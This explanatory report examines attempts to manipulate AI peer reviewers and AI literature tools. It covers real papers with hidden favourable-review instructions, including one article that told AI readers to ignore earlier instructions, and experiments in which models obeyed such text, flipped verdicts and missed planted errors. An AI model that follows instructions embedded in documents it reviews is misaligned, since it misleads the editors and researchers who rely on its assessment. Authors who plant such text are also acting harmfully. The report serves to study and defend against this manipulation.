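# Poisoning the scholarly record to manipulate AI peer-review and literature-review tools

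## How papers reach AI reviewers and AI literature tools

The scholarly record is the body of papers, preprints, references, reviews and retraction notices that researchers rely on. Poisoning it means adding false or manipulative material. People did this long before artificial intelligence, but papers now often reach people through large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems that read and write text, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Reviewers paste manuscripts into LLMs, a few conferences and journals run LLMs on submissions, and researchers use LLM-based search tools to find out what has been published on a question. An author can therefore try to get a better verdict than the work deserves by writing text aimed at the LLM.

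An AI reviewer is an LLM that assesses a manuscript, whether a journal runs it officially or a human reviewer consults it privately. An AI literature tool finds papers and summarises them to answer a question. The two process a paper at different stages, and following one paper through those stages is the easiest way to see where manipulation can enter.

### From submission to summary

Authors upload a PDF to a conference or a journal. An editor who opens it sees pages and may reject the paper without full peer review, which is called desk rejection. A PDF mostly holds directions for drawing marks on a page, so a program that needs the words has to recover them, either from the characters stored in the file or by optical character recognition (OCR), which reads text from an image of the page. Both methods make mistakes. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025),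 from the AI-detection company Pangram, reports that an ordinary PDF parser was inadequate for conference papers because it often mishandled line numbers, images and tables. The recovered text can therefore differ from the page, which is normally all a human reviewer sees.

The best-documented official AI reviewer is the one used at AAAI-26, the 2026 edition of a large artificial intelligence conference. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how it worked. The system brought the images in each PDF to a standard resolution, converted the paper to plain text by OCR, and gave the LLM both the PDF and the text. The LLM then assessed the paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in separate stages. It could run code to check the evaluations and the mathematics, and it could search the web when judging significance. Finally,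 it drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. Committee members saw the PDF and the finished review, which was labelled as AI-generated. The web search allowed the AI reviewer to read documents other than the manuscript, but Biswas and colleagues told the model to restrict its references to published work at relevant venues.

The private route leaves much less of a record. A human reviewer gives the manuscript to a chatbot, reads the reply and writes or pastes a review, and the editor sees only the review.

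If the paper passes peer review, the publisher puts it online. The authors may also have posted a preprint, a version that anyone can read before, or without, peer review. Scholarly indexes such as Google Scholar and PubMed then record the paper's title, authors and abstract, and some also index the full text and count citations from later papers. A person searching an index sees a title, a line or two of text and perhaps a citation count. If the paper proves unsound, the publisher can issue a retraction, a formal notice that nobody should rely on it, but this does not automatically change copies elsewhere.

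The last step begins when somebody types a question into an AI literature tool. The tool's retrieval system selects documents by ranking them on how well they match the question, and some systems also weigh signals such as citations or date. The LLM receives only the highest-ranked abstracts or passages and writes an answer from them. A human peer reviewer can look at the whole page, but the person who asked the question sees a few paragraphs with references, in which a paper may be reduced to one sentence, and may never open the paper itself.

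### Why an LLM can take a document's text for an instruction

An LLM receives the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the document as one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words), and computes its reply from the whole sequence. A word processor, by contrast, receives commands separately from a document's text, so opening a letter that contains the words "delete this file" does not delete anything.

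Developers mark where each part of the model's input begins, and they train models to give the user's request more weight than anything inside a document. This helps, but training only makes the behavior more likely and doesn't guarantee it. The model still has to judge from the text which sentences are requests and which are material to review. Reviewing makes that harder because a description of a new method should affect the review, while a sentence addressed to the reviewer should not, and both appear in the same text.

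Prompt injection is text placed in a document so that an LLM reading it acts on it as an instruction. *Detecting LLM-generated peer reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "indirect prompt injection" for an instruction in the manuscript file that the LLM processes but human reviewers do not notice. A hidden instruction is a prompt injection that human readers of the page do not see. Authors have put hidden instructions into real manuscripts to get favourable reviews, and conference organisers have done so to catch reviewers who use LLMs against the rules.

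### What a manipulator can falsify

A manipulator can mislead an AI tool that reads papers by giving it hidden instructions, falsifying a paper's findings, or faking signals of the paper's importance.

An LLM can pass on false findings without any trick, just by accurately summarising a paper that reports an experiment that never took place. Many of these papers come from paper mills, businesses that produce fake or worthless papers and sell authorship of them. A literature review, whether written by a person or a machine, is contaminated if it uses a fake or retracted paper as evidence.

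Signals of a paper's importance include its citation count, the standing of the journal and the authors' names. A citation cartel is a group of authors or journals that cite one another to raise their counts. Bought or traded citations don't change a paper's text, but they can affect whether anyone finds it. A retrieval system that weighs citations will use the inflated count as if it were genuine.

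Software that strips hidden instructions out of a PDF does not address invented data, which calls for provenance, a checkable record of who made a paper or dataset, when, and what has happened to it since. Neither measure addresses manipulated citation counts.

Hiding an instruction to an AI reviewer in a paper makes sense only if someone expects an LLM to read it. The same is true of planting a document where a retrieval system will find it in order to change the tool's answer. Paper mills and citation cartels are older than these tools, and their usual customers want a line on a CV or a better score in an evaluation. When an AI literature tool repeats a paper-mill product, the fraud was generally not aimed at the tool, though the person reading the answer is just as misinformed. A hidden instruction is close to proof of intent by itself, but an investigator who finds a fake paper in an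 AI answer needs other evidence to tell whether anyone was targeting the AI.

### How much reviewing already passes through AI

In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) describe AAAI-26 as the largest official deployment of AI reviewers to date. All 22,977 papers that reached full review in the main track received one labelled AI review and at least two human ones. Generating the AI reviews took less than a day and cost under a dollar a paper, and OpenAI donated the credits. The AI reviews carried no scores or recommendations, and they replaced no human reviewer. Of the committee members who answered a survey question about the AI review's influence, 13.8% agreed that it had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6% disagreed. An author who had swayed the AI reviewer would therefore still have needed the agreement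 of people who also had other reviews to consider.

Few other venues do this officially. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) collected the reviewer policies of 63 leading AI conferences and 48 leading medical journals in May 2026. Thirteen of the conferences and 28 of the journals prohibited reviewers from using AI. Most of the rest allowed limited uses, though 17 conferences had no policy. Only one conference, AAAI, and one journal, *IEEE Transactions on Medical Imaging*, ran their own AI-assisted reviewing. Of the 18 medical journals that allowed limited uses, 15 forbade reviewers to upload the manuscript. Elsevier has the same rule for its journals. According to *Using AI in peer review with confidence* (Panda, 2026), its reviewers may use AI to improve the language and structure of a report they wrote themselves, but should not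 share the manuscript with it.

Reviewers use LLMs well beyond what these rules allow. The most widely quoted estimate is for ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews and required authors and reviewers to disclose any LLM use. Emi ran Pangram's detector over the reviews and classed 15,899 of them (21%) as fully AI-generated. More than half showed some AI involvement, which includes light editing. Pangram sells the detector, so it has an interest in a high estimate. However, Emi also ran the detector on ICLR reviews from 2022, and it never mistook a fully human review for a fully AI-generated one.

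Shen and Wang (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, trained a different detector and flagged a similar share of reviews, 392 of 1,961, but at the previous year's conference, ICLR 2025. Because the years differ, the match is weaker support than it looks. They also flagged 50 of 406 reviews (about 12%) from 2025 at the journal *Nature Communications*. They flagged almost no reviews from 2022 and 2023 at either venue, which suggests that false alarms are rare. However, all their AI-written training examples came from one LLM, so the detector may miss text from others.

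Because each paper gets several reviews, fully AI-written reviews reach considerably more than a fifth of papers when they make up a fifth of reviews. If they fall at random, a paper with four reviewers has about a 60% chance of getting at least one.

Another limitation of detectors is that they examine the prose of the review, while a hidden instruction matters only if an LLM read the manuscript. A reviewer may have a chatbot explain the paper and then write the review unaided, or may give it only a finished review to polish. Surveys can separate these uses, and the best one comes from ICML 2026, another large machine-learning conference. ICML ran two policies side by side, one banning LLMs and one allowing reviewers to give submissions to privacy-compliant LLMs for help with understanding, though not with judgement. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*,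 surveyed the reviewers afterwards. Of the 1,311 who answered, 50.5% had used an LLM. Among these users, 73.8% had polished their own text with it and 66.5% had used it to understand the paper, so roughly a third of all respondents had used an LLM to understand a submission. Of 732 reviewers under the ban, 165 (22.5%) admitted to using one. The true figure is probably higher, because the survey left out reviewers whom the organisers had already caught and people tend to under-report breaking rules.

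Estimates of AI use in peer review vary widely outside computer science. The publisher Frontiers reported in *Most peer reviewers now use AI, and publishing policy must keep pace* (2025) that 53% of reviewers use AI, based on a survey of 1,645 researchers in May and June 2025. IOP Publishing's *AI and Peer Review 2025* (2025) puts the share at 32% of 348 respondents, mostly in the physical sciences. Only 46 of them had used AI to digest or summarise an article under review, and six had uploaded a full article and asked for a report. In medicine, Ng, Bhavsar and colleagues found in *Attitudes and Perceptions Toward the Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots* that 70.8% of reviewers had never used a chatbot for peer review, but only 3.0% of the researchers who opened the invitation completed the survey. AI use in reviewing seems to be common in machine learning and present in all other fields,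 but there is no precise figure for science as a whole.

### How many researchers use AI literature tools

Figures for literature search are even less reliable, because many surveys measure AI use in general. The 84% in Wiley's *AI Adoption Jumps to 84% Among Researchers* (2025) counts any use of AI, so it is weak evidence of how many researchers rely on AI to find papers.

Evans (2026), in *How AI is transforming researchers' daily work*, reports that 58% of the roughly 3,000 researchers in Elsevier's 2025 survey had used AI tools for work, up from 37% a year earlier. The article also reports that 61% use AI to find and summarise new studies and 51% use it for literature reviews. The 61% can hardly refer to the whole sample, since only 58% had used AI for work. If both figures refer to AI users, then about 35% of all the researchers surveyed use AI to find and summarise studies, and about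 30% use it for literature reviews.

Springer Nature's market researchers got a lower number by asking a narrower question. Jarvis and Penny (2025), in *Researchers’ Use of AI for Content Discovery and Submission Decisions*, asked 3,804 researchers how they typically discover research content. AI tools were selected by 23%, compared with 65% for specialist search engines such as Google Scholar. Most of the AI users named ChatGPT, a general chatbot, rather than a tool built for scholarship. Nearly all of them also used other methods, and only about 4% of respondents relied mainly or exclusively on AI tools. Only 18% agreed that they trust AI recommendations of research content, while 42% disagreed. All three surveys date from 2025, and AI use has probably spread further since, given that it grew by 21 percentage points in a year in Elsevier's data.

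Checking the references against other sources gives readers some protection from a planted or fake paper, but those who read only the answer have just the protection the tool provides.

### What each kind of evidence can settle

High exposure does not show that manipulation happens or that it works, and researchers have studied both questions in several ways. A documented case, such as a manuscript containing a hidden instruction, shows that someone attempted manipulation, but not how many others did or, usually, whether the attempt had any effect.

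Researchers measure the effect of manipulation in controlled experiments. They compare an AI reviewer's outputs for the same paper with and without an alteration, or a literature tool's answers to the same question with and without a planted document. The results hold for the models and papers tested, but models change within months, so a result from 2024 may be a poor guide to the systems of late 2026. Laboratory results also cannot establish that anyone is manipulating these tools outside the lab.

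Field evidence comes from working conferences, journals and public tools, with real reviewers and whatever defences are in place. ICML 2026 is an unusually good example because the organisers randomly assigned some papers to either a ban on LLM use or a permissive policy. Kim and colleagues found that 27.0% of the papers switched to the ban were accepted, against 26.5% of those left under the permissive policy. Many reviewers broke the rules, so this compares the two policies rather than reviewing with and without AI. Such evidence is scarce because it needs organisers willing to experiment on their own conference.

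Large-scale measurements such as Emi's count estimate how common something is, and their accuracy depends on the detector. The detector's error rate hardly matters when the estimate is 21%, but it matters a great deal for rare things. Suppose one paper in a thousand is fraudulent, and a detector catches all of these but also flags one honest paper in a thousand. About half the papers it flags will then be honest.

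## Hidden instructions found in real papers

### The preprints of July 2025

The first cases to attract wide notice were on arXiv, the preprint server most computer scientists use. Reporters for Nikkei, a Japanese newspaper, searched English-language preprints there and found 17 with hidden instructions for AI tools to give a good review. According to Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025), the lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries, including Waseda University in Japan, KAIST in South Korea, Peking University and Columbia University. Most of the papers were in computer science, and the instructions were one to three sentences long.

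Lin (2026), a psychologist at Yonsei University in Seoul, then ran separate keyword searches and counted 18 such preprints as of 7 July 2025, one more than Nikkei, in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*. The journal *Nature* also counted 18, with authors from 44 institutions in 11 countries, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*. The three counts probably cover mostly the same papers, so adding them together would be a mistake. The institution totals differ so much because Nikkei counted only lead authors' institutions, while *Nature* seems to have counted every author's.

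Lin sorted the instructions into four types. Ten papers told the LLM to write only a positive review, and two of these also told it not to highlight any negatives. Three papers told it to recommend acceptance and supplied the reasons, such as novelty and rigour. Two made both requests. The remaining three gave the LLM an outline for the whole review, with strengths to emphasise and minor weaknesses to mention.

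Authors were evidently copying from one another. In Lin's list, 17 of the 18 papers share their instruction word for word with at least one other paper, and the eighteenth differs from the most common version only by a short opening phrase. *Nature* traced the idea to a November 2024 social media post in which an Nvidia researcher suggested that authors getting harsh reviews from LLMs could hide guidance for the LLM in the paper.

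The arXiv identifiers in Lin's list fit that account. An identifier begins with the year and month the paper first appeared and can end with a version number. Six of the 18 papers first appeared before November 2024, and Lin lists a second or third version of each. Of the 12 later papers, 11 are first versions. Some authors seem to have added the line while revising older papers, although an identifier can't show when a line was added.

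### The "lazy reviewer" defence

Authors who spoke to Nikkei disagreed about whether hiding instructions was acceptable. An associate professor at KAIST called the hidden instruction inappropriate and said that the paper, which was due to appear at ICML 2025, would be withdrawn. A Waseda professor defended the practice as "a counter against 'lazy reviewers' who use AI". The argument is that many conferences forbid reviewers to delegate their judgement to an LLM, so text that only an LLM would normally read affects only reviewers who break the rule.

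The grievance behind the hidden instructions is real, as the ICLR figures suggest that authors at machine-learning conferences have good reason to expect an AI-written review now and then. Timothée Poisot, a biologist at the University of Montreal, once received a review that still contained a chatbot's offer of a revised version "with improved clarity and structure". His first reaction to the Nikkei story was that the trick was brilliant, because reviewers who use AI are not playing fair either.

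Lin replies that the instructions don't look like traps. A trap should expose the reviewer without benefiting the author, for example by telling the LLM to review a different paper, but all 18 preprints asked for praise. Praise also seems unlikely to catch anybody, since a pasted-in favourable review gives the editor nothing odd to notice. The three papers with outlines are the worst examples, because listing a few small weaknesses makes a review look more like an ordinary human one, when a trap should make it easier to spot.

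ICML, which barred its 2025 reviewers from using LLMs to produce their reviews, ruled on the question that same month. Its *Publication Ethics* calls a hidden instruction scientific misconduct if the author meant it to obtain a favourable review. It compares this to bribery, where an author who offers a bribe is guilty even though the reviewer is not supposed to take it. ICML accepted the premise of the defence, since it permits hidden text that serves only to detect LLM use, but it rejected the idea that a request for praise counts as detection.

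The bribery comparison is a good answer to the argument that the reviewer is also at fault. If anything, it understates the author's fault, since a bribed reviewer knows about the bribe, while a reviewer who consults a chatbot may not know that the manuscript contains instructions. The defence also applies only where there is a ban to enforce. AAAI-26 officially ran an AI reviewer, and one of ICML 2026's two policies let reviewers use LLMs to understand submissions. In those settings, a hidden request for praise would mislead people who were following the rules.

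The seriousness of the offence is disputed. Lin classes it as a questionable research practice, a category for conduct that breaches research ethics but falls short of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. The reasoning is that this label applies without proof of intent, and the copied wording suggests that some authors were passing along a trick without much thought. Lin allows that a case could approach misconduct if the deception were demonstrable and materially affected an editorial decision. Few cases could be shown to meet the second condition, because a reviewer's private chatbot session leaves the editor no record. ICML's test, which depends on the author's intent, is easier to apply, at least where the hidden text asks only for a good review.

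### A published article and another preprint

Lin also searched four other preprint servers (SSRN, PsyArXiv, bioRxiv and medRxiv) and found no hidden instructions. A Google Scholar search found none in published, peer-reviewed papers either. By November 2026 there were examples both on these servers and in peer-reviewed papers.

The published case was an article in *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering*, a Taylor & Francis journal, by five academics at Northeast Forestry University in China. Jones (2026), in *More AI Prompts Found in Journal Papers*, reports that the article, published in October, contained a prompt telling an AI reader to ignore its earlier instructions, write a positive review and omit anything negative. Zeynep Arsel, a marketing professor at Concordia University in Montreal, drew attention to it on LinkedIn, and the publisher opened an investigation.

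On 19 November Taylor & Francis confirmed that it had retracted the article for breaching its editorial policies, according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026). Jones's article came out in Inside Higher Ed a day later but still describes the investigation as open. Citing Retraction Watch, Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026) reports that the authors confirmed to Taylor & Francis that they had inserted the instruction in a revised version of the manuscript.

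The admission removes the usual doubt about who put the text there and whether it was an accident. Authors normally revise after a first round of reviews, so the first reviewers presumably saw a manuscript without the instruction, and only a later reading could have been affected. It is not publicly known whether any reviewer used an LLM. The journal's own checks failed to remove the text between revision and publication. Arsel blamed reviewers who don't read the papers, authors trying to game an increasingly ruthless system, and publishers who have automated steps such as the final copyediting.

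Nick Brown, a visiting scholar at Linnaeus University in Sweden who investigates suspect papers, found the other case on SSRN. According to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026), he searched Google Scholar for typical injection phrases out of curiosity and found a preprint with a hidden instruction asking for a favourable verdict. He reported it on PubPeer, where researchers comment on papers, and wrote that the text had no other reasonable interpretation. The paper's journal version does not contain the instruction. Somebody may have removed it deliberately, or it may have been lost during production, and it is unclear which version the reviewers saw. A search limited to journal articles would have missed this paper.

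### Sanctions and rules

The consequences for authors have depended a good deal on timing. ICML learned of the problem in 2025, after it had decided which papers to accept. A preliminary investigation found hidden instructions in a handful of accepted papers. The organisers judged desk rejection too severe because the conference was about a week away and the authors had probably booked travel. They contacted the authors and reported them to the conference's oversight committee and board. Smithsonian magazine, again relying on *Nature*, reports that several of the papers found in July 2025 were withdrawn from conferences or that their authors asked arXiv to remove them. The Taylor & Francis retraction is the heaviest penalty in these cases, and that case is the only one where the authors are known to have admitted the insertion to the publisher.

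Most publishers' AI policies still focus on what reviewers may do with a manuscript and give less coverage to what authors may put in one. Tomorrow's Publisher cites a study of 194 researchers, reviewers and editors, which concluded that existing misconduct rules do not clearly cover manipulation aimed at AI. KAIST's press office said the university had not known about the instructions and did not tolerate them. The university promised in 2025 to write guidelines on the use of AI.

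South Korea has gone further by setting national rules. In September 2026 the science ministry issued an ethics guide on AI in state-funded research, after a committee of the national science advisory council approved it. According to a Korean newspaper report, Edaily's *“AI가 쓴 연구라도 책임은 연구자”…국가R&D에 AI 윤리 가이드* (2026), the main principle is that researchers keep both the responsibility for the final result and the rights to it, even when AI has helped. Six days later Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) listed South Korean guidelines that ban hidden prompts and restrict AI use, which are very probably the same guide. Unlike a conference's policy, a condition on public funding applies wherever the researcher submits the paper, though enforcing it still depends on somebody finding the hidden text.

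### How common hidden instructions are

People found nearly all of the known cases by searching for familiar phrases or by chance. Lin rightly describes the count of 18 as a lower bound, not an estimate of incidence. A search engine returns only public documents that it has indexed and that contain a phrase the searcher thought of. The manuscripts that reviewers receive matter most, but most journals and conferences keep them confidential. These counts would miss a paper that was submitted with a hidden instruction and later posted as a clean preprint.

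Calculating the rate of hidden instructions from a count of cases requires a known set of papers, all checked the same way, and some idea of how many cases the check misses. ICML was in a good position to do this in 2025 because it had every submission, but it reported only "a handful" of cases, from an investigation it called preliminary.

The cases are also poor evidence that hidden instructions affect decisions. For that to happen, a reviewer has to give the manuscript to an LLM, the LLM has to obey the instruction, and the resulting review has to change the editor's decision. Text of this kind has raised AI reviewers' scores in controlled experiments, but there is no public evidence that all three steps occurred for any of the real papers. The ICML papers were accepted, but so were thousands of others. A higher acceptance rate among papers with hidden instructions would suggest an effect,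 but ICML reported cases only among accepted papers, so that rate can't be calculated.

Researchers have measured how often hidden instructions appear in job applications, where the motive is similar and employers commonly use software to screen applicants. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 196,682 résumés held by the recruiting-software company hireEZ. Their detector first picked out text that a human reader would not see, then used an LLM to judge whether each passage was an attempt at manipulation or a harmless by-product of formatting. It flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%.

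From hand checks of a sample, Zhang and colleagues estimated that about 86% of the flags were correct, which lowers the rate to roughly 0.9%. They still regard 1% as conservative because the detector may miss cases. To test for misses, they inspected 100 résumés that this detector and a second one had both passed, and found nothing hidden. But that result is compatible with hidden text in up to about 3% of the résumés that both detectors passed, and a rate that high would mean more undetected cases than detected ones.

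The larger problem with borrowing the 1% figure is that most of these résumés contained no instruction. In over 90% of the flagged cases the hidden text was ordinary professional content, most often a list of skills, put there so that matching software would count it. Explicit instructions to an AI system made up 9.5% of the flagged résumés in one of the two datasets and 4.3% in the other. That comes to about 140 résumés, or one in 1,400, and it is the better comparison for a hidden instruction in a manuscript. (The searches of 2025 looked for instructions, so they would not have caught hidden keywords in papers.)

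Hidden keywords also predate LLM screening. In the longer-running dataset, the share of résumés with any hidden text stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell back to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. Zhang and colleagues suspect that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and fear of getting caught caused the fall, but they did not test either explanation. They had no data on who was hired, so, as with the paper cases, it is unclear whether the trick worked.

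It is hard to say whether hidden instructions would be more or less common in manuscripts than in résumés. They may be less common because an author signs a paper that may stay in the scholarly record for decades, while an applicant may send the same résumé to dozens of employers who will never discuss it with each other. On the other hand, machine learning authors know that many of their reviewers use LLMs, and the idea has already spread among them, along with ready-made wording.

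Hidden instructions are much rarer on the open web, and most of them have other purposes. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of a public archive's October 2025 crawl, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. After grouping similar matches and inspecting them, they confirmed 12,075 of the 27,860 matches as real instructions to AI systems. These were on 9,676 pages, or about eight per million, across 285 hosts (roughly, separate websites).

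More than half of the raw matches were false alarms, typically tutorials, documentation and news articles that quote the phrases. Searches of the scholarly literature have the same problem, because many papers about prompt injection now quote such phrases too. Copying is as common on the web as it was on arXiv. In the full collection, which adds about 3,300 instructions from two other sources, 54 templates account for 95% of the cases.

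Website owners had placed about 80% of the instructions in the archive. Many wanted to stop AI systems from using their content or to identify bots among their visitors, which is closer to what the Waseda professor claimed to be doing. Only about a tenth of the full collection, some 1,500 instructions, were attempts to manipulate somebody's reputation. These are the closest equivalent on the web to an author's request for a good review.

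## Experiments on AI reviewers: hidden instructions and flattering rewrites

The hidden instructions found in real manuscripts do not show whether any AI reviewer obeyed them. Controlled experiments can test this, and most have found large effects, even from visible changes to a paper's text. However, many of the AI reviewers would have praised the papers anyway, so the headline figures may overstate how much the manipulation changed their reviews.

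### Hidden instructions in controlled tests

In *Are We There Yet?* (2024), Ye, Pang and colleagues ran one of the first of these experiments. They had GPT-4o review papers submitted to ICLR 2024, with and without hidden text asking for a favourable review, and trained a separate model to turn each written review into a rating out of 10. With the hidden text, the average rating rose from 5.34, borderline at ICLR, to 7.99, a clear acceptance. Human reviewers had raised 53% of the points in the original AI reviews, but only 16% of those in the manipulated ones. Two other AI review systems also gave higher ratings, one going from 3.40 to 6.27 and the other from 5.82 to 7.26.

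Ye and colleagues then simulated the effect on a whole conference. When they replaced 5% of the human reviews with manipulated AI reviews, 12% of the papers in the top 30% (roughly the share ICLR accepts) fell out of that group. Replacing human reviews with unmanipulated AI reviews also changed the ranking, but less. For 5% of a conference's reviews to come from LLMs that had obeyed hidden instructions, such instructions would have to be far more common than the known cases suggest.

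Choi, Jun and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in medicine, reported in *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models* (*JAMA Network Open*). They made four versions of one urology paper, one without planted errors and three with errors in the methods, the results or the discussion. Three small, cheap models (Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini) reviewed each version 30 times under each condition. None of them recommended acceptance without hidden text, but they almost always did with it. Hidden text also raised the average score on a five-point quality scale from 2.50 to 5.00 for Gemini, from 3.14 to 4.85 for GPT-4o mini and from 4.00 to 4.99 for Claude.

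The hidden text also made the models worse at finding the errors. The share of reviews that caught every planted error fell from 18.9% to 8.5%. Nearly all of this fall came from the version with errors in the methods, where the rate dropped from 56.3% to 25.6%. For the other two versions, the rate was below 0.5% with or without the hidden text. Choi and colleagues also counted the reviews that found at least one error. By this looser test, only the version with errors in the results showed a clear decline, from 74.4% to 62.2%.

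The models therefore still identified many of the errors but recommended acceptance. A careful reader of one of these reviews might notice that the recommendation does not fit the criticisms. All of this evidence also comes from one paper. Thirty repetitions are enough to establish how consistently a model treats that paper, but they provide little evidence of how it would treat a different one.

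*Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025) tested ten models on 1,000 submissions to ICLR 2024. Each model reviewed the papers with no added instruction, with an instruction to be favourable, and with one to be unfavourable. Keuper counted a rating of borderline accept or better as an acceptance. With the favourable instruction, six of the ten models accepted 99% or 100% of the papers.

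Most of those six models could accept few additional papers. With no instruction, Mistral Medium accepted 99% of the papers, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 98%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 nano 94% each. (Keuper's abstract puts the baseline at over 95% "in many models", but only two of the ten models had a baseline that high.) The favourable instruction made a very large difference only for GPT-5-mini, which went from accepting 54% of the papers to accepting all of them. The results for the unfavourable instruction are better evidence that the models were obeying, because five of the six accepted no papers when given it.

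Three open models, versions of DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, barely reacted to either hidden instruction. This may not be a sign of robustness, because they also followed the reviewer's instructions poorly. More than half of their reviews gave a rating that does not exist on ICLR's form, most often a 4. Since a 4 does not count as an acceptance, this may also explain why they accepted only 6% to 14% of the papers. Keuper speculates that models are easier to manipulate when they follow instructions precisely. A careless reviewer would also prefer models that do so, because their answers fit the review form.

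### How lenient AI reviewers are without any manipulation

Keuper points out that authors have little reason to cheat if the AI reviewer rates every paper favorably. Human reviewers gave the same 1,000 papers a borderline accept or better in 43% of their ratings. Keuper had told the models that ICLR accepts fewer than a quarter of its submissions.

The leniency is greatest for weak papers. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, had GPT-5-mini review 1,441 papers from ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022, another large machine-learning conference. Its ratings averaged 6.86 out of 10, against 5.70 from human reviewers. They were 2.48 points higher than people's for ICLR papers that people had rated 3.5 on average, and 0.34 points lower for those that people had rated 7.5.

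Zhu and colleagues calculated that GPT-5-mini would have accepted 479 of the 500 rejected ICLR papers in their sample, or 95.8%. This probably overstates the model's leniency, since they set the pass mark at 5, which ICLR's form describes as marginally below the acceptance threshold. With a pass mark of 6, GPT-5-mini passed 82% of the whole ICLR sample, whereas ICLR had accepted only half. Even if ICLR had rejected every paper the model failed, the model must have passed nearly two-thirds of the rejected papers.

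Asking for a tougher review did not solve this. When Zhu and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to act as the most critical reviewer on the committee, the share of papers that received an 8 fell from 50% to 7%. Most of the papers that lost their 8 received a 6 instead, so the share with a 6 or better only fell from 82% to 80%.

Results for newer models conflict. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, compared 12 models with human reviewers on 898 papers. On the papers from ICLR 2025, Llama 3.3 70B's ratings were 1.81 points higher than the human reviewers' ratings, but GPT-5.4's were 0.54 points lower. By contrast, in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026), GPT reviewers gave papers from ICLR 2026 an average of 7.3 and Claude reviewers gave 6.1, while human reviewers gave 4.3.

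The choice of papers probably explains part of the difference. Li, Xiong and colleagues balanced their ICLR 2025 papers across four outcomes, three of them grades of acceptance, so ICLR had accepted about three-quarters of the papers. Baumann and colleagues drew papers at random from the submissions, which would include many more weak ones. If AI reviewers give most papers a fairly good score, they will look strict on a strong sample and lenient on a weak one. The two teams also gave their models different reviewing instructions, and Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that instructions can change ratings substantially.

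A lenient AI reviewer is itself a problem, and it also makes manipulation experiments hard to interpret. If a model already accepts 94% of papers, an instruction that raises this to 99% changes few outcomes, even though it may completely control the model.

### Whether a warning helps

If a model obeys text in a manuscript because it mistakes the text for a request, the obvious remedy is to tell it not to. In *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection*, Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues (2026) tested this on 180 medical manuscripts in critical care and cardiology, half preprints and half recent articles from leading journals. They used GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Opus 4. Each model gave a verdict on the original manuscript and then on a copy with a hidden instruction to reach the opposite verdict. It then reviewed the altered copy again, after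 a request to disregard any recommendation in the manuscript and report any it found.

The models reversed their verdicts in 608 of 720 tests (84.4%) without the warning and in 553 (76.8%) with it. Tomazini and colleagues concluded that warning the models does not meaningfully reduce their susceptibility.

This conclusion is right about the totals, but the totals mostly measure attempts to turn an acceptance into a rejection, which no dishonest author wants. At the first reading, the models accepted between 82% (Claude) and 98% (DeepSeek) of the manuscripts. The hidden instruction always called for the opposite verdict, so it called for rejection in 643 of the 720 tests and for acceptance in only 77. The results look different when the four models are combined and each direction is counted separately.

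| What the hidden instruction asked for | Tests | Verdicts reversed, no warning | Verdicts reversed, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection of a paper the model had accepted | 643 | 550 (86%) | 522 (81%) |
| Acceptance of a paper the model had rejected | 77 | 58 (75%) | 31 (40%) |
| All tests | 720 | 608 (84%) | 553 (77%) |

The warning cut the success rate of instructions meant to turn a rejection into an acceptance from 75% to 40%. These 77 tests were about a tenth of the total but accounted for 27 of the 55 reversals that the warning prevented. Claude improved most, from 15 reversals in 32 tests to 3, while the other three models together went from 43 in 45 to 28. Tomazini and colleagues' own regression analysis also found that Gemini and Claude were much less likely to reverse a verdict after the warning when the instruction asked for acceptance.

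So the claim that warnings do not help is too strong for the case that matters most to an editor. But a warning is still not a good defence, since 40% is a high success rate for a trick that takes almost no effort. The rate is also uncertain, because there were only 77 tests and some of them involved the same manuscript reviewed by different models. If the tests were independent, the true rate could be from about 30% to 50%.

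The 40% may also include reversals that the hidden text did not cause. An LLM can give different answers to the same request, and Tomazini and colleagues asked for only one verdict per condition. It is therefore unclear how many of the 77 rejections would have become acceptances if the models had reviewed the unaltered manuscripts again. It could be a fair number for models that accept most manuscripts. Claude's rejections, at least, seem to have been stable, because only 3 of the 32 changed after the warning.

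The reversals in the other direction are also hard to interpret. With the warning, Claude noticed the hidden instruction in 98.8% of manuscripts but still switched from acceptance to rejection in 67 of 148 tests. These counts are consistent with Claude obeying an instruction it had recognised as illegitimate, but also with it rejecting manuscripts because they contained manipulative text, which is a good reason for a reviewer to reject them.

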